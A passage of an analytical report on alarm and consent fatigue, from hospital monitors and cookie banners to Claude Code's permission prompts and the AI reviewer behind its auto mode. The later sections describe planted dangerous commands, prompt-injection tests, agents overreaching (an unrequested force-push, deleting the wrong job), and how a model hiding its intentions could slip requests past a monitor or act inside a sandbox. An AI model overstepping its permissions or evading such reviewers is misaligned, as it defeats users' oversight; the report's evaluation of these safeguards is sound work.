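Boston Medical Center cut audible alarms on a cardiac unit by 89%, from 87,823 to 9,967 a week, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Deborah Whalen and colleagues published the results in 2014. The hospital widened the heart-rate limits that trigger an alarm, and nurses adjusted the limits for individual patients. It also raised heart-rate alarms from "warning" to "crisis" level, which required staff to act immediately (Linson, 2014, *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue*). Having to respond to every alarm gives nurses a good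 reason to correct a badly chosen limit.

Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reported that patients and staff were more satisfied. In PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*, the hospital's director of clinical engineering says that staff responded more to the remaining alarms because all were actionable. That is a manager's impression, not a measured response time. The project also compared one unit before and after the change, so it can't separate the effect of the new settings from that of the extra attention staff gave to alarms during the trial.

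Projects elsewhere achieved less. In *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, new default settings in one intensive care unit cut the targeted alarms by 24%, but the settings and accompanying training did not improve nurses' attitudes or alarm fatigue. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses who received a manual on alarms responded effectively to 47% of alarms, up from 39%.

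The Boston method included adjusting alarm limits to each patient, which depends on nurses finding the time. In *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, which appears to draw on the same patients as Drew and colleagues, nurses changed the heart-rate limits for only 51% of the patients who had heart-rate alarms, and made the first change after a median of 17.9 hours. They typically raised the upper limit by five beats per minute, and the alarms did not become less frequent. One of Drew's patients, who had a permanently irregular heartbeat, averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days because the patient's normal heart rate was just above the limit.

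Many alarms also end by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have avoided most of them. That delay would be unacceptable when a heart stops, but it matters little for an alarm that nurses typically answer after ten minutes.

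Hospitals can also sort alarms by severity. On the San Francisco monitors, a crisis alarm beeps continually, a warning beeps twice, an advisory beeps once, and a message appears only as text. This kept 85% of all alarms silent. But the hospital had raised the alarm for one heart rhythm, which guidelines say needs no treatment, from the manufacturer's silent level to a two-beep warning. That rhythm set off 4,361 audible alarms in a month, and none of them coincided with a resuscitation call. Sorting by severity reduces fatigue only if someone keeps checking which alarms belong at the top levels.

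*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, covers the same idea for prescribing alerts, along with two other remedies: requiring a written reason to override a severe alert, and using software that learns how each prescriber responds and suppresses alerts accordingly. Studies at single hospitals have found each remedy feasible. However, if a prescriber overrides every alert without reading it, the software may learn to hide dangerous alerts along with harmless ones.

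A lower override rate after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts doesn't prove that staff are paying more attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had received 1,000 alerts and acted on 70. If the hospital then removed 500 alerts that nobody acted on, the pharmacists would act on 70 out of 500, and the override rate would fall to 86% without any change in their behaviour. They would still save the time spent dismissing those 500 alerts.

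Staff's own reports of alarm fatigue are also unreliable. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses in Germany and found that those who worked more than eight days a month reported no more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. The survey was small enough that it could have missed a moderate difference. Low scores can also mean that staff have stopped relying on the alarms. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue* felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

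### Effects on patients

The projects that reduced alarms mostly documented less noise and, in Boston, happier staff, but not fewer deaths or injuries. Linson credits the Boston changes with improving patient safety, but the result reported in Becker's Hospital Review is only that nobody attributed an adverse event to them. Serious events are rare enough that a short trial can easily miss an increase. For example, if 300 patients pass through a unit without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%.

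The best evidence of a benefit to patients from fewer alarms comes from monitoring fewer people. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites research that associates standardised, guideline-based heart monitoring with less monitoring, lower costs and better clinical outcomes. It also cites a study of low-risk patients admitted with chest pain, in which monitoring changed the treatment of only 0.2% while producing 4.7 alarms per hour. The association with better outcomes doesn't show that fewer alarms helped, because hospitals that follow guidelines on monitoring may follow them in other areas too.

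Wearable monitors are bringing the problem to more patients. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that examined alerts. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. In some studies, staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, or the hospital switched alarms off because earlier experience had shown that nurses couldn't keep up with them.

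### Blocking a dangerous prescription

If clinicians override most alerts, software can make overriding harder. A hard stop blocks an order, while a soft alert only warns. Brian Strom and his team at the University of Pennsylvania tested something close to a hard stop on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom chose the pair carefully, and told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that it was one of very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

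*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the team randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals to the block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk. In the block group, a pop-up window stopped the order. A clinician who urgently needed the antibiotic for a patient could call the pharmacy or enter one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia, in the window. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts.

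The block worked far better than the phone calls. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group cases that would have triggered an alert. Because the team assigned clinicians at random, the difference is good evidence that the block caused the change. Neither Bonafide's nor Ancker's study could show that the number of alarms caused the differences it found. The block's effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have got used to the block or learned to get around it.

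The university's ethics board at first questioned whether a control group was ethical, because the block seemed certain to work. After about six months, it stopped the trial because four patients in the block group had gone without treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received it as prevention. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

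It is unknown whether the block did more good than harm, because the researchers did not count how many patients bled. The alerts in the block group concerned 52 patients, and the block delayed treatment for four of them. If the difference of 44 percentage points between the groups also held per patient, the block kept about 23 patients off the combination, or about six for each delay. By this rough estimate, the block was worthwhile only if the bleeding it prevented among six patients outweighed the harm of one delay. In the formula for the value of asking, these delays count toward c, the cost of the interruption. A block on an urgent order can raise c from a few seconds of the doctor's time to several days of missed treatment.

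After the trial, both hospitals used the pharmacist's phone call. Strom said that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

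## Consent dialogs and app permissions

A company that asks for consent usually profits when people agree, and it also designs the question, whereas hospitals and browser makers gain nothing when someone ignores a real alarm. The consent dialog lets users approve or refuse the company's next action, such as opening an account on its terms or setting tracking cookies, the small files that let advertisers recognise a visitor from site to site.

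Consent requests also differ from warnings because they often have no right answer. Two careful people can disagree about whether a shop should be allowed to track them, whereas a site either is or isn't a phishing site. Researchers therefore can't measure a catch rate unless they plant a clause that nobody would knowingly accept. Otherwise, they can compare how people answer when the layout changes, or ask them afterwards whether they regret their choice.

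### Agreeing out of habit

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in one of twelve versions with different wording and presentation. They used response times and whether users opened the online help to tell considered answers from reflexive ones. Fewer users agreed when the request was polite or the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary. The effect of politeness surprised them, because social psychologists had found that it makes people more willing to comply. They argue that users had learned from years of software licence agreements to accept anything that looks like one. The more a version resembled a licence agreement, the more often users accepted it blindly.

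Some users may also have learned from the polite versions that they were free to refuse. Either way, some people who agreed to the versions that looked compulsory might have refused if they had thought about it. They had chosen to use a privacy tool, so they probably cared more than most people about their data.

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network they had made up. They planted clauses in its terms of service that allowed the company to share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and to take a user's first-born child as payment. Nearly three quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. All the students then saw the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read at a normal adult pace. They spent 51 seconds on them on average,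 and 98% missed the planted clauses.

The setting encouraged the students to trust the site. According to CIO's *Goodbye, firstborn children*, they believed that their university was working with NameDrop and that they were evaluating the site before its launch. No court would enforce the clause about the child, so missing it did them no harm. But the result isn't limited to students. In a later experiment, described in Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*, 83% of 500 people aged 50 and over accepted terms that obliged them to give up a kidney or another "redundant" organ.

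Each student joined NameDrop only once, so repetition during the experiment can't explain why they didn't read the documents. Their length is a better explanation. Students who felt more overloaded with information were less likely to read terms of service, and many saw policies as a nuisance that kept them from what they wanted. Reading both NameDrop documents would have taken about 45 minutes, worth $15 at $20 an hour, for a service they might use once. Sending reviewers fewer requests won't help much if each one still takes that long to check.

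### From installation to first use

Android's early permission screens were much shorter, and most people ignored them too. When a user installed an app, Android listed the permissions the app wanted, such as sending text messages at the user's expense. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports an internet survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey participants correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Slides by Egelman (2012), a co-author of the paper, report that 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know permissions existed.

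In a group of 25 people, 17% is about four, so the laboratory result alone is consistent with a true share of roughly 5% to 36%. The survey gives a similar figure, but it relies on people's own accounts of how careful they are.

The screen appeared after the user had already chosen an app, when refusing meant looking for another. The list also didn't explain why the app requested each permission. A person can't judge whether a request for the camera is reasonable without knowing whether the app will use it to scan a receipt or film the room.

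Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved requests for the most sensitive permissions from installation to run time. An app now asks to use the camera when it first needs it, such as when the user taps a button to take a photo. The situation provides much of the missing explanation, and the user can refuse one permission and keep the app. Later versions let users grant some permissions for one use, and they block an app from asking again after the user has refused twice. The 2012 figures give a reason for this change, but they cover only the installation screen, so they can't show how much it helped.

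A run-time request still comes while the user is trying to get something done, and a request with no obvious reason is as hard to judge as a permission on the old install-time list. An AI agent's confirmation requests always arrive at run time, but the user often can't see which part of the task a command serves, so the request also needs to state its purpose.

### Layouts that steer the answer

Cookie banners grew out of European privacy law. A 2002 directive gave people the right to refuse cookies, and a 2009 revision required websites to get consent first, according to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*. Most European sites depend on advertising or visitor statistics, so they have a reason to design banners that people accept.

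Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested how the design of consent notices affects people's responses by showing different versions to 82,890 visitors to a German online shop over four months. The first of three experiments varied the notice's position for 14,135 visitors, who were most likely to respond when it was in the lower left part of the screen. In another, more visitors accepted tracking when they had only two options than when they had to allow each category of cookie, or each company, separately. Highlighting one button or ticking boxes in advance also had a large effect.

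Visitors who had to allow each company separately may have consented less because ticking many boxes is tedious, not because they valued their privacy more. A visitor who doesn't bother gives no consent. Tired people tend to choose whichever answer takes the least effort, so fatigue can lower the approval rate as well as raise it.

A dialog's layout can also lead people to agree to things they don't want. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, tested consent dialogs on 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a highlighted default button agreed to more uses of their data than the control group. They were also worse at remembering what they had agreed to, regretted their choice more often and found the dialog more deceptive. The regret matters because a higher acceptance rate alone could mean that the button only saved time for people who were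 happy to agree.

*Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024) reports a field experiment in which people installed a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the cookie banners they saw. Even without steering, people accepted all cookies more than half of the time. Of the manipulative designs, hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance most. Extra clicks hardly deterred anyone from getting past browser warnings because users wanted to visit the site, but many people don't want to refuse cookies enough to make the effort of an extra click.

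The same applies to an agent's confirmation requests. If a user can approve with the Enter key but has to type an explanation to refuse, a tired user will approve more often, whatever the request.

Approval rates for cookies are even harder to interpret than those for agents' actions. *Românii sunt printre cei mai reticenți europeni când vine vorba de cookie-uri*, a Romanian news report, gives figures from TAGGRS, a company that sells tools for collecting website data. TAGGRS analysed 17.4 billion events, such as page views, from the first nine months of 2026. The share with full consent fell from 71.3% in January to 65.2% in September, but this may not mean that people had become more careful, because active refusals also fell, from 13.9% to 12.6%. More events had no recorded choice, partly because browser extensions blocked the banner or sites had set it up wrongly.

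### A browser setting instead of banners

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting people answer consent requests through a setting instead of a banner. The proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would require websites and apps to accept machine-readable signals of consent or refusal, and browser makers to offer a way to send them (summarized in Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*). The browser would send the signal with each visit, so the site would not need a banner. News media would be exempt because the Commission didn't want to endanger their advertising income.

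Some browsers had offered a similar signal, Do Not Track, more than 15 years earlier, but the advertising industry ignored it, according to *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org. The Commission therefore made its signal binding. In *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe's Cookie Banner Problem*, Kollnig (2026) argues that online advertising hasn't collapsed even though twelve US states now require companies to honour a browser signal called the Global Privacy Control. This is limited evidence of how a wider European rule would affect revenue, because Kollnig works on this kind of technology and supports the proposal, and the American signal covers only the sale and sharing of data.

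The proposal has not become law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the proposal's central idea, the browser-based signal, from its draft in June 2026 and adopted a negotiating position without it on 21 October. The law firm Lewis Silkin confirmed the removal in November in *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has yet to agree its own position. Members had tabled 1,840 amendments by August, according to Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?*, and the lead negotiators were aiming for a committee vote before February 2027. Talks between the two institutions can start only after that, and Parliament could still try to restore the signal.

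Much of the dispute concerns money. Google warned governments that browser-level consent would make advertising revenue collapse. The privacy group noyb replied that Google's figures assumed a central off switch for all advertising, which the Commission had never proposed (PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*). The European Publishers Council welcomed the Council's decision to drop the signal because it would have given browser makers more control over publishers' relationships with readers (*Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal*, 2026). The objections from Google and the publishers may have merit, but these companies lose income when people refuse consent. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) wanted to keep the signal.

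The Council would also reduce the number of banners by allowing more cookies without consent, such as those that measure a site's audience or keep a device secure. For other cookies, a site would have to offer one-click refusal and, if the user refused, wait at least four months before asking again about the same purpose, according to KOSMO's *Datenschutz oder Profit*. The Commission had proposed six months, and Germany wanted three. The Council's cookie rules would not apply until 24 months after adoption.

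The length of that pause matters because it limits how often a site may ask again after a refusal. Under the Council's text, a site shouldn't ask again while a visitor's consent remains valid, as Playtech's *UE vrea să elimine o parte dintre mesajele enervante* explains. Suppose a regular visitor has a 95% chance of refusing each request, as in the earlier login example. Over three years, a site could ask six times with a six-month pause, nine times with a four-month pause and twelve times with a three-month pause. The chance that the visitor agrees at least once is then 26%, 37% or 46%. Visitors can withdraw consent later if they notice that they gave it.

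### When one answer covers many cases

Making a choice once saves attention, but the choice may not fit every later case. According to newmoney's *Ο GR.EC.A. στηρίζει την ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για τη διαγραφή του άρθρου 88b*, Greece's e-commerce association objects that general consent through a browser may not be the specific and informed consent that EU law requires. Its members have a commercial interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound for people who accept all tracking in a browser menu, since they can't know which companies will receive their data. It is much weaker for people who refuse, because the law doesn't require a refusal to be specific or informed.

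Advocates of the signal have tried to answer the objection by making the signal more precise. The Commission's version would have let people manage their choice for each website, according to netzpolitik.org, and 19 groups that want Parliament to restore the signal ask for it to bind each company separately for each purpose (Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). But each distinction gives the user another decision to make, and a setting with a separate answer for every site and purpose would bring back most of the questions it was meant to remove.

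Whether a single answer in the browser is good enough also depends on how well people answer each site's banner. Suppose someone visits 100 sites and, after careful thought, would accept tracking on 20 of them. If they are tired of banners and click "accept" on 90 sites at random, about 26 of their answers will match their real preferences. A single refusal in the browser would match 80. If they would accept tracking on 50 of the sites, both methods would match 50. Someone who read every banner carefully would do better than either method, but the acceptance of NameDrop's terms suggests that such readers are rare.

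Counting matches gives every mistake equal weight, although some are more serious than others. Someone whose general refusal blocks a useful feature can change the setting for that site, but someone whose general consent covers a company they would never have trusted may be unable to get the data back once that company has passed it on. Permissions granted at first use carry a similar risk, as do standing rules for agents. Someone who lets a map app see their location to find a street also lets it use their location later for other purposes, including ones that a future update adds.

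## Claude Code: what people approved, and the test with a planted dangerous command

Phone apps ask for a permission once or twice, but a coding agent can ask its user for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. Until August 2026, Claude Code started new sessions in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode, unless the user had chosen another. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the agent in this mode reads files freely but asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), except for some commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file.

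Developers call these confirmation requests permission prompts. In an example from Anthropic, the prompt shows a one-line description, "Run the test suite", then the command itself, then a list of answers. The user can approve the command once, approve it and similar commands from then on, or refuse. A lasting approval for a shell command is permanent within that project, while one for file edits ends with the session. Refusing is slightly more trouble than approving, because "No" without a comment usually stops the agent until the user tells it what to do next.

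### How often people agree

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic concludes that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If so, the high approval rate is weaker evidence of reflexive approval, since a careful reviewer in the earlier example of 10,000 requests also approved nearly 98%.

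The rise from 93% to 97% is also weak evidence of growing fatigue. Neither article explains which users or sessions Anthropic counted. Anthropic released new models between the two articles, and if those models proposed fewer bad commands, users had less to refuse.

In plan mode, Claude studies a project and proposes changes before it edits anything, and the user accepts the plan or sends it back. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Users don't agree to everything Claude proposes, so general over-trust in the model can't fully explain the 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

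Users can reject a plan, though, because they would prefer a different design for their project, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. The menu's option for refusing, "No, keep planning", encourages this. Many users also see plans because they switched plan mode on, which suggests that they wanted to review something. A command to run the tests gives them much less to disagree with, so the two rejection rates would differ widely even if everyone read every request.

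### The planted command

In 2026 Anthropic measured people's catch rate and compared it with that of auto mode, a setting in which a second model, called the classifier, judges the agent's actions in place of the user.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

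Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused. By subtraction, testers and auto mode both stopped 137 commands (143 − 6) and both allowed 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
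| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance. If the 1,053 trials were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for auto mode.

The table also shows that a second check by these testers would have added little. Auto mode alone caught 89.0% of the commands, and auto mode and the testers together caught 89.6%, or 943 commands. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, instead of 6. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

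### Misses early in the session

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. In the earlier example of an irreversible $5,000 loss, a question is worth $1.20 at a catch rate of 17% and nothing at 5%.

Most of the misses would have happened even without this decline. If all the testers had refused at the early rate of 17%, they would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and still approved about 874. The decline therefore accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses. Even past 50 prompts, where testers missed 95 of every 100 dangerous commands, they would have missed 83 at the early rate.

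Some of the early misses may still come from habituation. "Early" can mean after a dozen prompts, and in the brain scans, attention to browser warnings dropped at the second showing. Testers who use coding agents at work may also have been used to the dialog before the test. Other misses may come from lack of expertise, which has nothing to do with repetition. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), about a similar reviewer at OpenAI, lists it beside fatigue as a reason users approve commands they don't fully understand. Shorter sessions or breaks don't help a person who can't tell what a command does.

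The students in the app-store experiment knew which permissions to refuse, and they turned down 87% of risky apps at the start. Anthropic's testers, who had not been told that refusing dangerous commands was part of the job, had a refusal rate 70 percentage points lower. The two tasks were very different, but the gap suggests that people do much better when they know what they are looking for.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the position of the planted command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others from the start. People who approve everything at a glance get through more prompts in an hour than people who read each one, so they would be over-represented among the late cases. Randomly assigning some testers to see the command at the 5th prompt and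 others at the 60th would rule out this explanation, provided that testers didn't drop out along the way.

### What the test leaves open

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures in the article announcing auto mode as the new default, where it also reported that business-plan customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). The vendor recorded the responses, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose the commands and the comparison. It hasn't released the commands, the testers' tasks or the individual results.

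The testers also weren't working in their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a folder was deleted, and they had a paid task to finish. Laboratory participants likewise clicked through far more browser warnings than people did in everyday use. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The first effect seems likely to be stronger. If so, developers protecting their own work would catch more than 13.6%, but no comparable field measurement exists to show how much more.

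The study doesn't report how often auto mode or the testers blocked harmless commands. A reviewer that blocked 89% of all commands, harmless or not, would have matched auto mode's score but been useless. Figures from other sources make it unlikely that auto mode did this, and they allow a rough estimate for the testers. If testers refused ordinary prompts at the same 3% rate as Claude Code's users, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. That would be better than blind clicking, which would produce equal rates, but far short of a careful review.

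Anthropic also doesn't state how many different commands it planted. If the 1,053 trials repeated a small set, the results depend heavily on that set, and the confidence intervals above are too narrow. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous and appeared in prompts at arbitrary points in the task, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps towards the goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent asked to cancel a user's job tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A person, or an automated reviewer that checks whether the user asked for an action, may find a planted command easier to spot than a mistake like this.

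### The reviewer's errors on real work

Anthropic had tested auto mode on real cases of overreach in March, but without human reviewers for comparison. Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. The first quickly answers yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer. File reads and edits inside the project never reach the reviewer.

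Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, used to measure false alarms. The second was 52 real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
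|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first stage alone would have stopped about 850 of 10,000 harmless actions, and the two together stopped about 40. But adding the second stage also lowered the catch rate on overreach from 93% to 83%, so the reviewer missed more than twice as much. Anthropic could have cut false alarms more simply by raising the first stage's threshold, but if the usual bell curves apply, reaching the same 0.4% false-alarm rate that way would have lowered the catch rate to about 59%. The reasoning step therefore appears to separate dangerous from harmless actions better, rather than just block less.

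The 17% is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed. If the actions nobody noticed are harder to recognise, the reviewer's true miss rate is higher.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Users who read the prompt themselves can judge this better, because they know what they meant. Anthropic therefore wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and that it was no substitute for such review on high-stakes systems.

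A false alarm from this reviewer is less of a problem than one from a person. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach, so the user may never hear of it. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Of the manual approval sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.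 The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions were more realistic than the experiment because the users had their own work at risk. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional, and people who chose it may have worked on safer projects or given clearer instructions.

Different flagging rates could also distort the comparison. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 6 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic reports neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions it examined.

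Using a model as the grader may have made auto mode look safer than it was. Auto mode's most common error is to mistake a vague request for permission. The grader had to decide how explicitly the user had asked for each action, which is nearly the same judgement, so a similar model may make the same mistake. It would then record harm that auto mode had wrongly allowed as harm the user had requested. Human graders who didn't know which mode was used could check a sample for this error.

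### Attack tests and outside replies

Anthropic's August article claims that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Two more of those measures came from outside firms, but their published results include no human reviewers. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode's reviewer, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the reviewer fails in ordinary use.

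Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Little of this was due to auto mode's reviewer, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the same models ran without auto mode's protection. Repeating each scenario ten times gives less information than 720 different scenarios would. If the ten runs of each scenario always agreed, no successes in 72 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 4%.

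Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded to the announcement the next day in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is a better answer than constant approval. He also noted that the reviewer had let 11% of the planted commands through, and asked for more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

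Willison's example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download program is malicious and copies out all the data it can reach. Because the command looks like ordinary preparation, he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. A person reading the same command in a permission prompt would have no more information. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, because that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad command.

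*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in April by researchers outside Anthropic, stress-tested auto mode's reviewer. The August figure for humans, 13.6%, comes only from Anthropic's experiment, which no other group appears to have repeated.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, where commands can change only certain files and can't use the network. When an action needs to go beyond the sandbox, Auto-review sends the permission request to a separate agent instead of the user.

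Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7, and after 4 of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue. Only 3 actions ended with a question to the user, which fits their estimate that sessions stop for approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

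Most of that drop comes from requests that the reviewer approves, so its value depends on whether those requests were safe. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a March sample of requests that users had approved. This measures agreement with users, which is poor evidence that an action was harmless if those users were approving without reading.

Their safety figures come from test cases instead. Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three main attack categories and 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, close to auto mode's 89% on the planted commands. The two companies used different cases, so the similar figures for overreach don't show that the reviewers are equally good. Anthropic found that real overreach can be harder to catch than invented examples.

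Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it can't guarantee security. They add that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. They give no catch rate for people, so the 13.6% can't be checked against OpenAI's data.

### The new default

When Anthropic launched auto mode as a preview in March, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, because the reviewer might still allow risky actions. From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, although some were asked once whether to switch. Enterprise customers, and developers who reach Claude through the API or a cloud provider, still had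 to turn auto mode on. Anthropic planned to make it their default too within about a month, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan and provider, with exceptions such as organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The experiment with 1,053 testers covered only coding, and Anthropic states that the data in its August article are specific to Claude Code. Those figures therefore don't show how well the reviewer judges other kinds of action, such as sending a message or changing a calendar.

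Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions before high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment offers limited guidance on how well that would work, because its testers met one dangerous command among routine prompts, whereas an engineer checking a single change to a live database knows that it matters. But the early catch rate of 17% is a reason not to assume that people will read a command closely just because they have seen few others that day.

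## How and why users switch permission prompts off

Users who tire of permission prompts can change the settings to stop them. The smallest step is to answer "Yes, don't ask again", which creates a standing rule. According to Anthropic, if the command chains several others together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five. A user who approves "git status && npm test" this way won't have to approve the test command again in that project. Anthropic says Claude Code omits the option when the prompt can't show everything the rule would allow.

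Users can also write allow-rules by hand in a settings file. A rule can name one exact command or use an asterisk to match many, so "npm run *" allows every script a project defines. The same file can hold ask-rules, which produce a prompt, and deny-rules, which block the command. If several rules match, a deny-rule overrides an ask-rule, which overrides an allow-rule.

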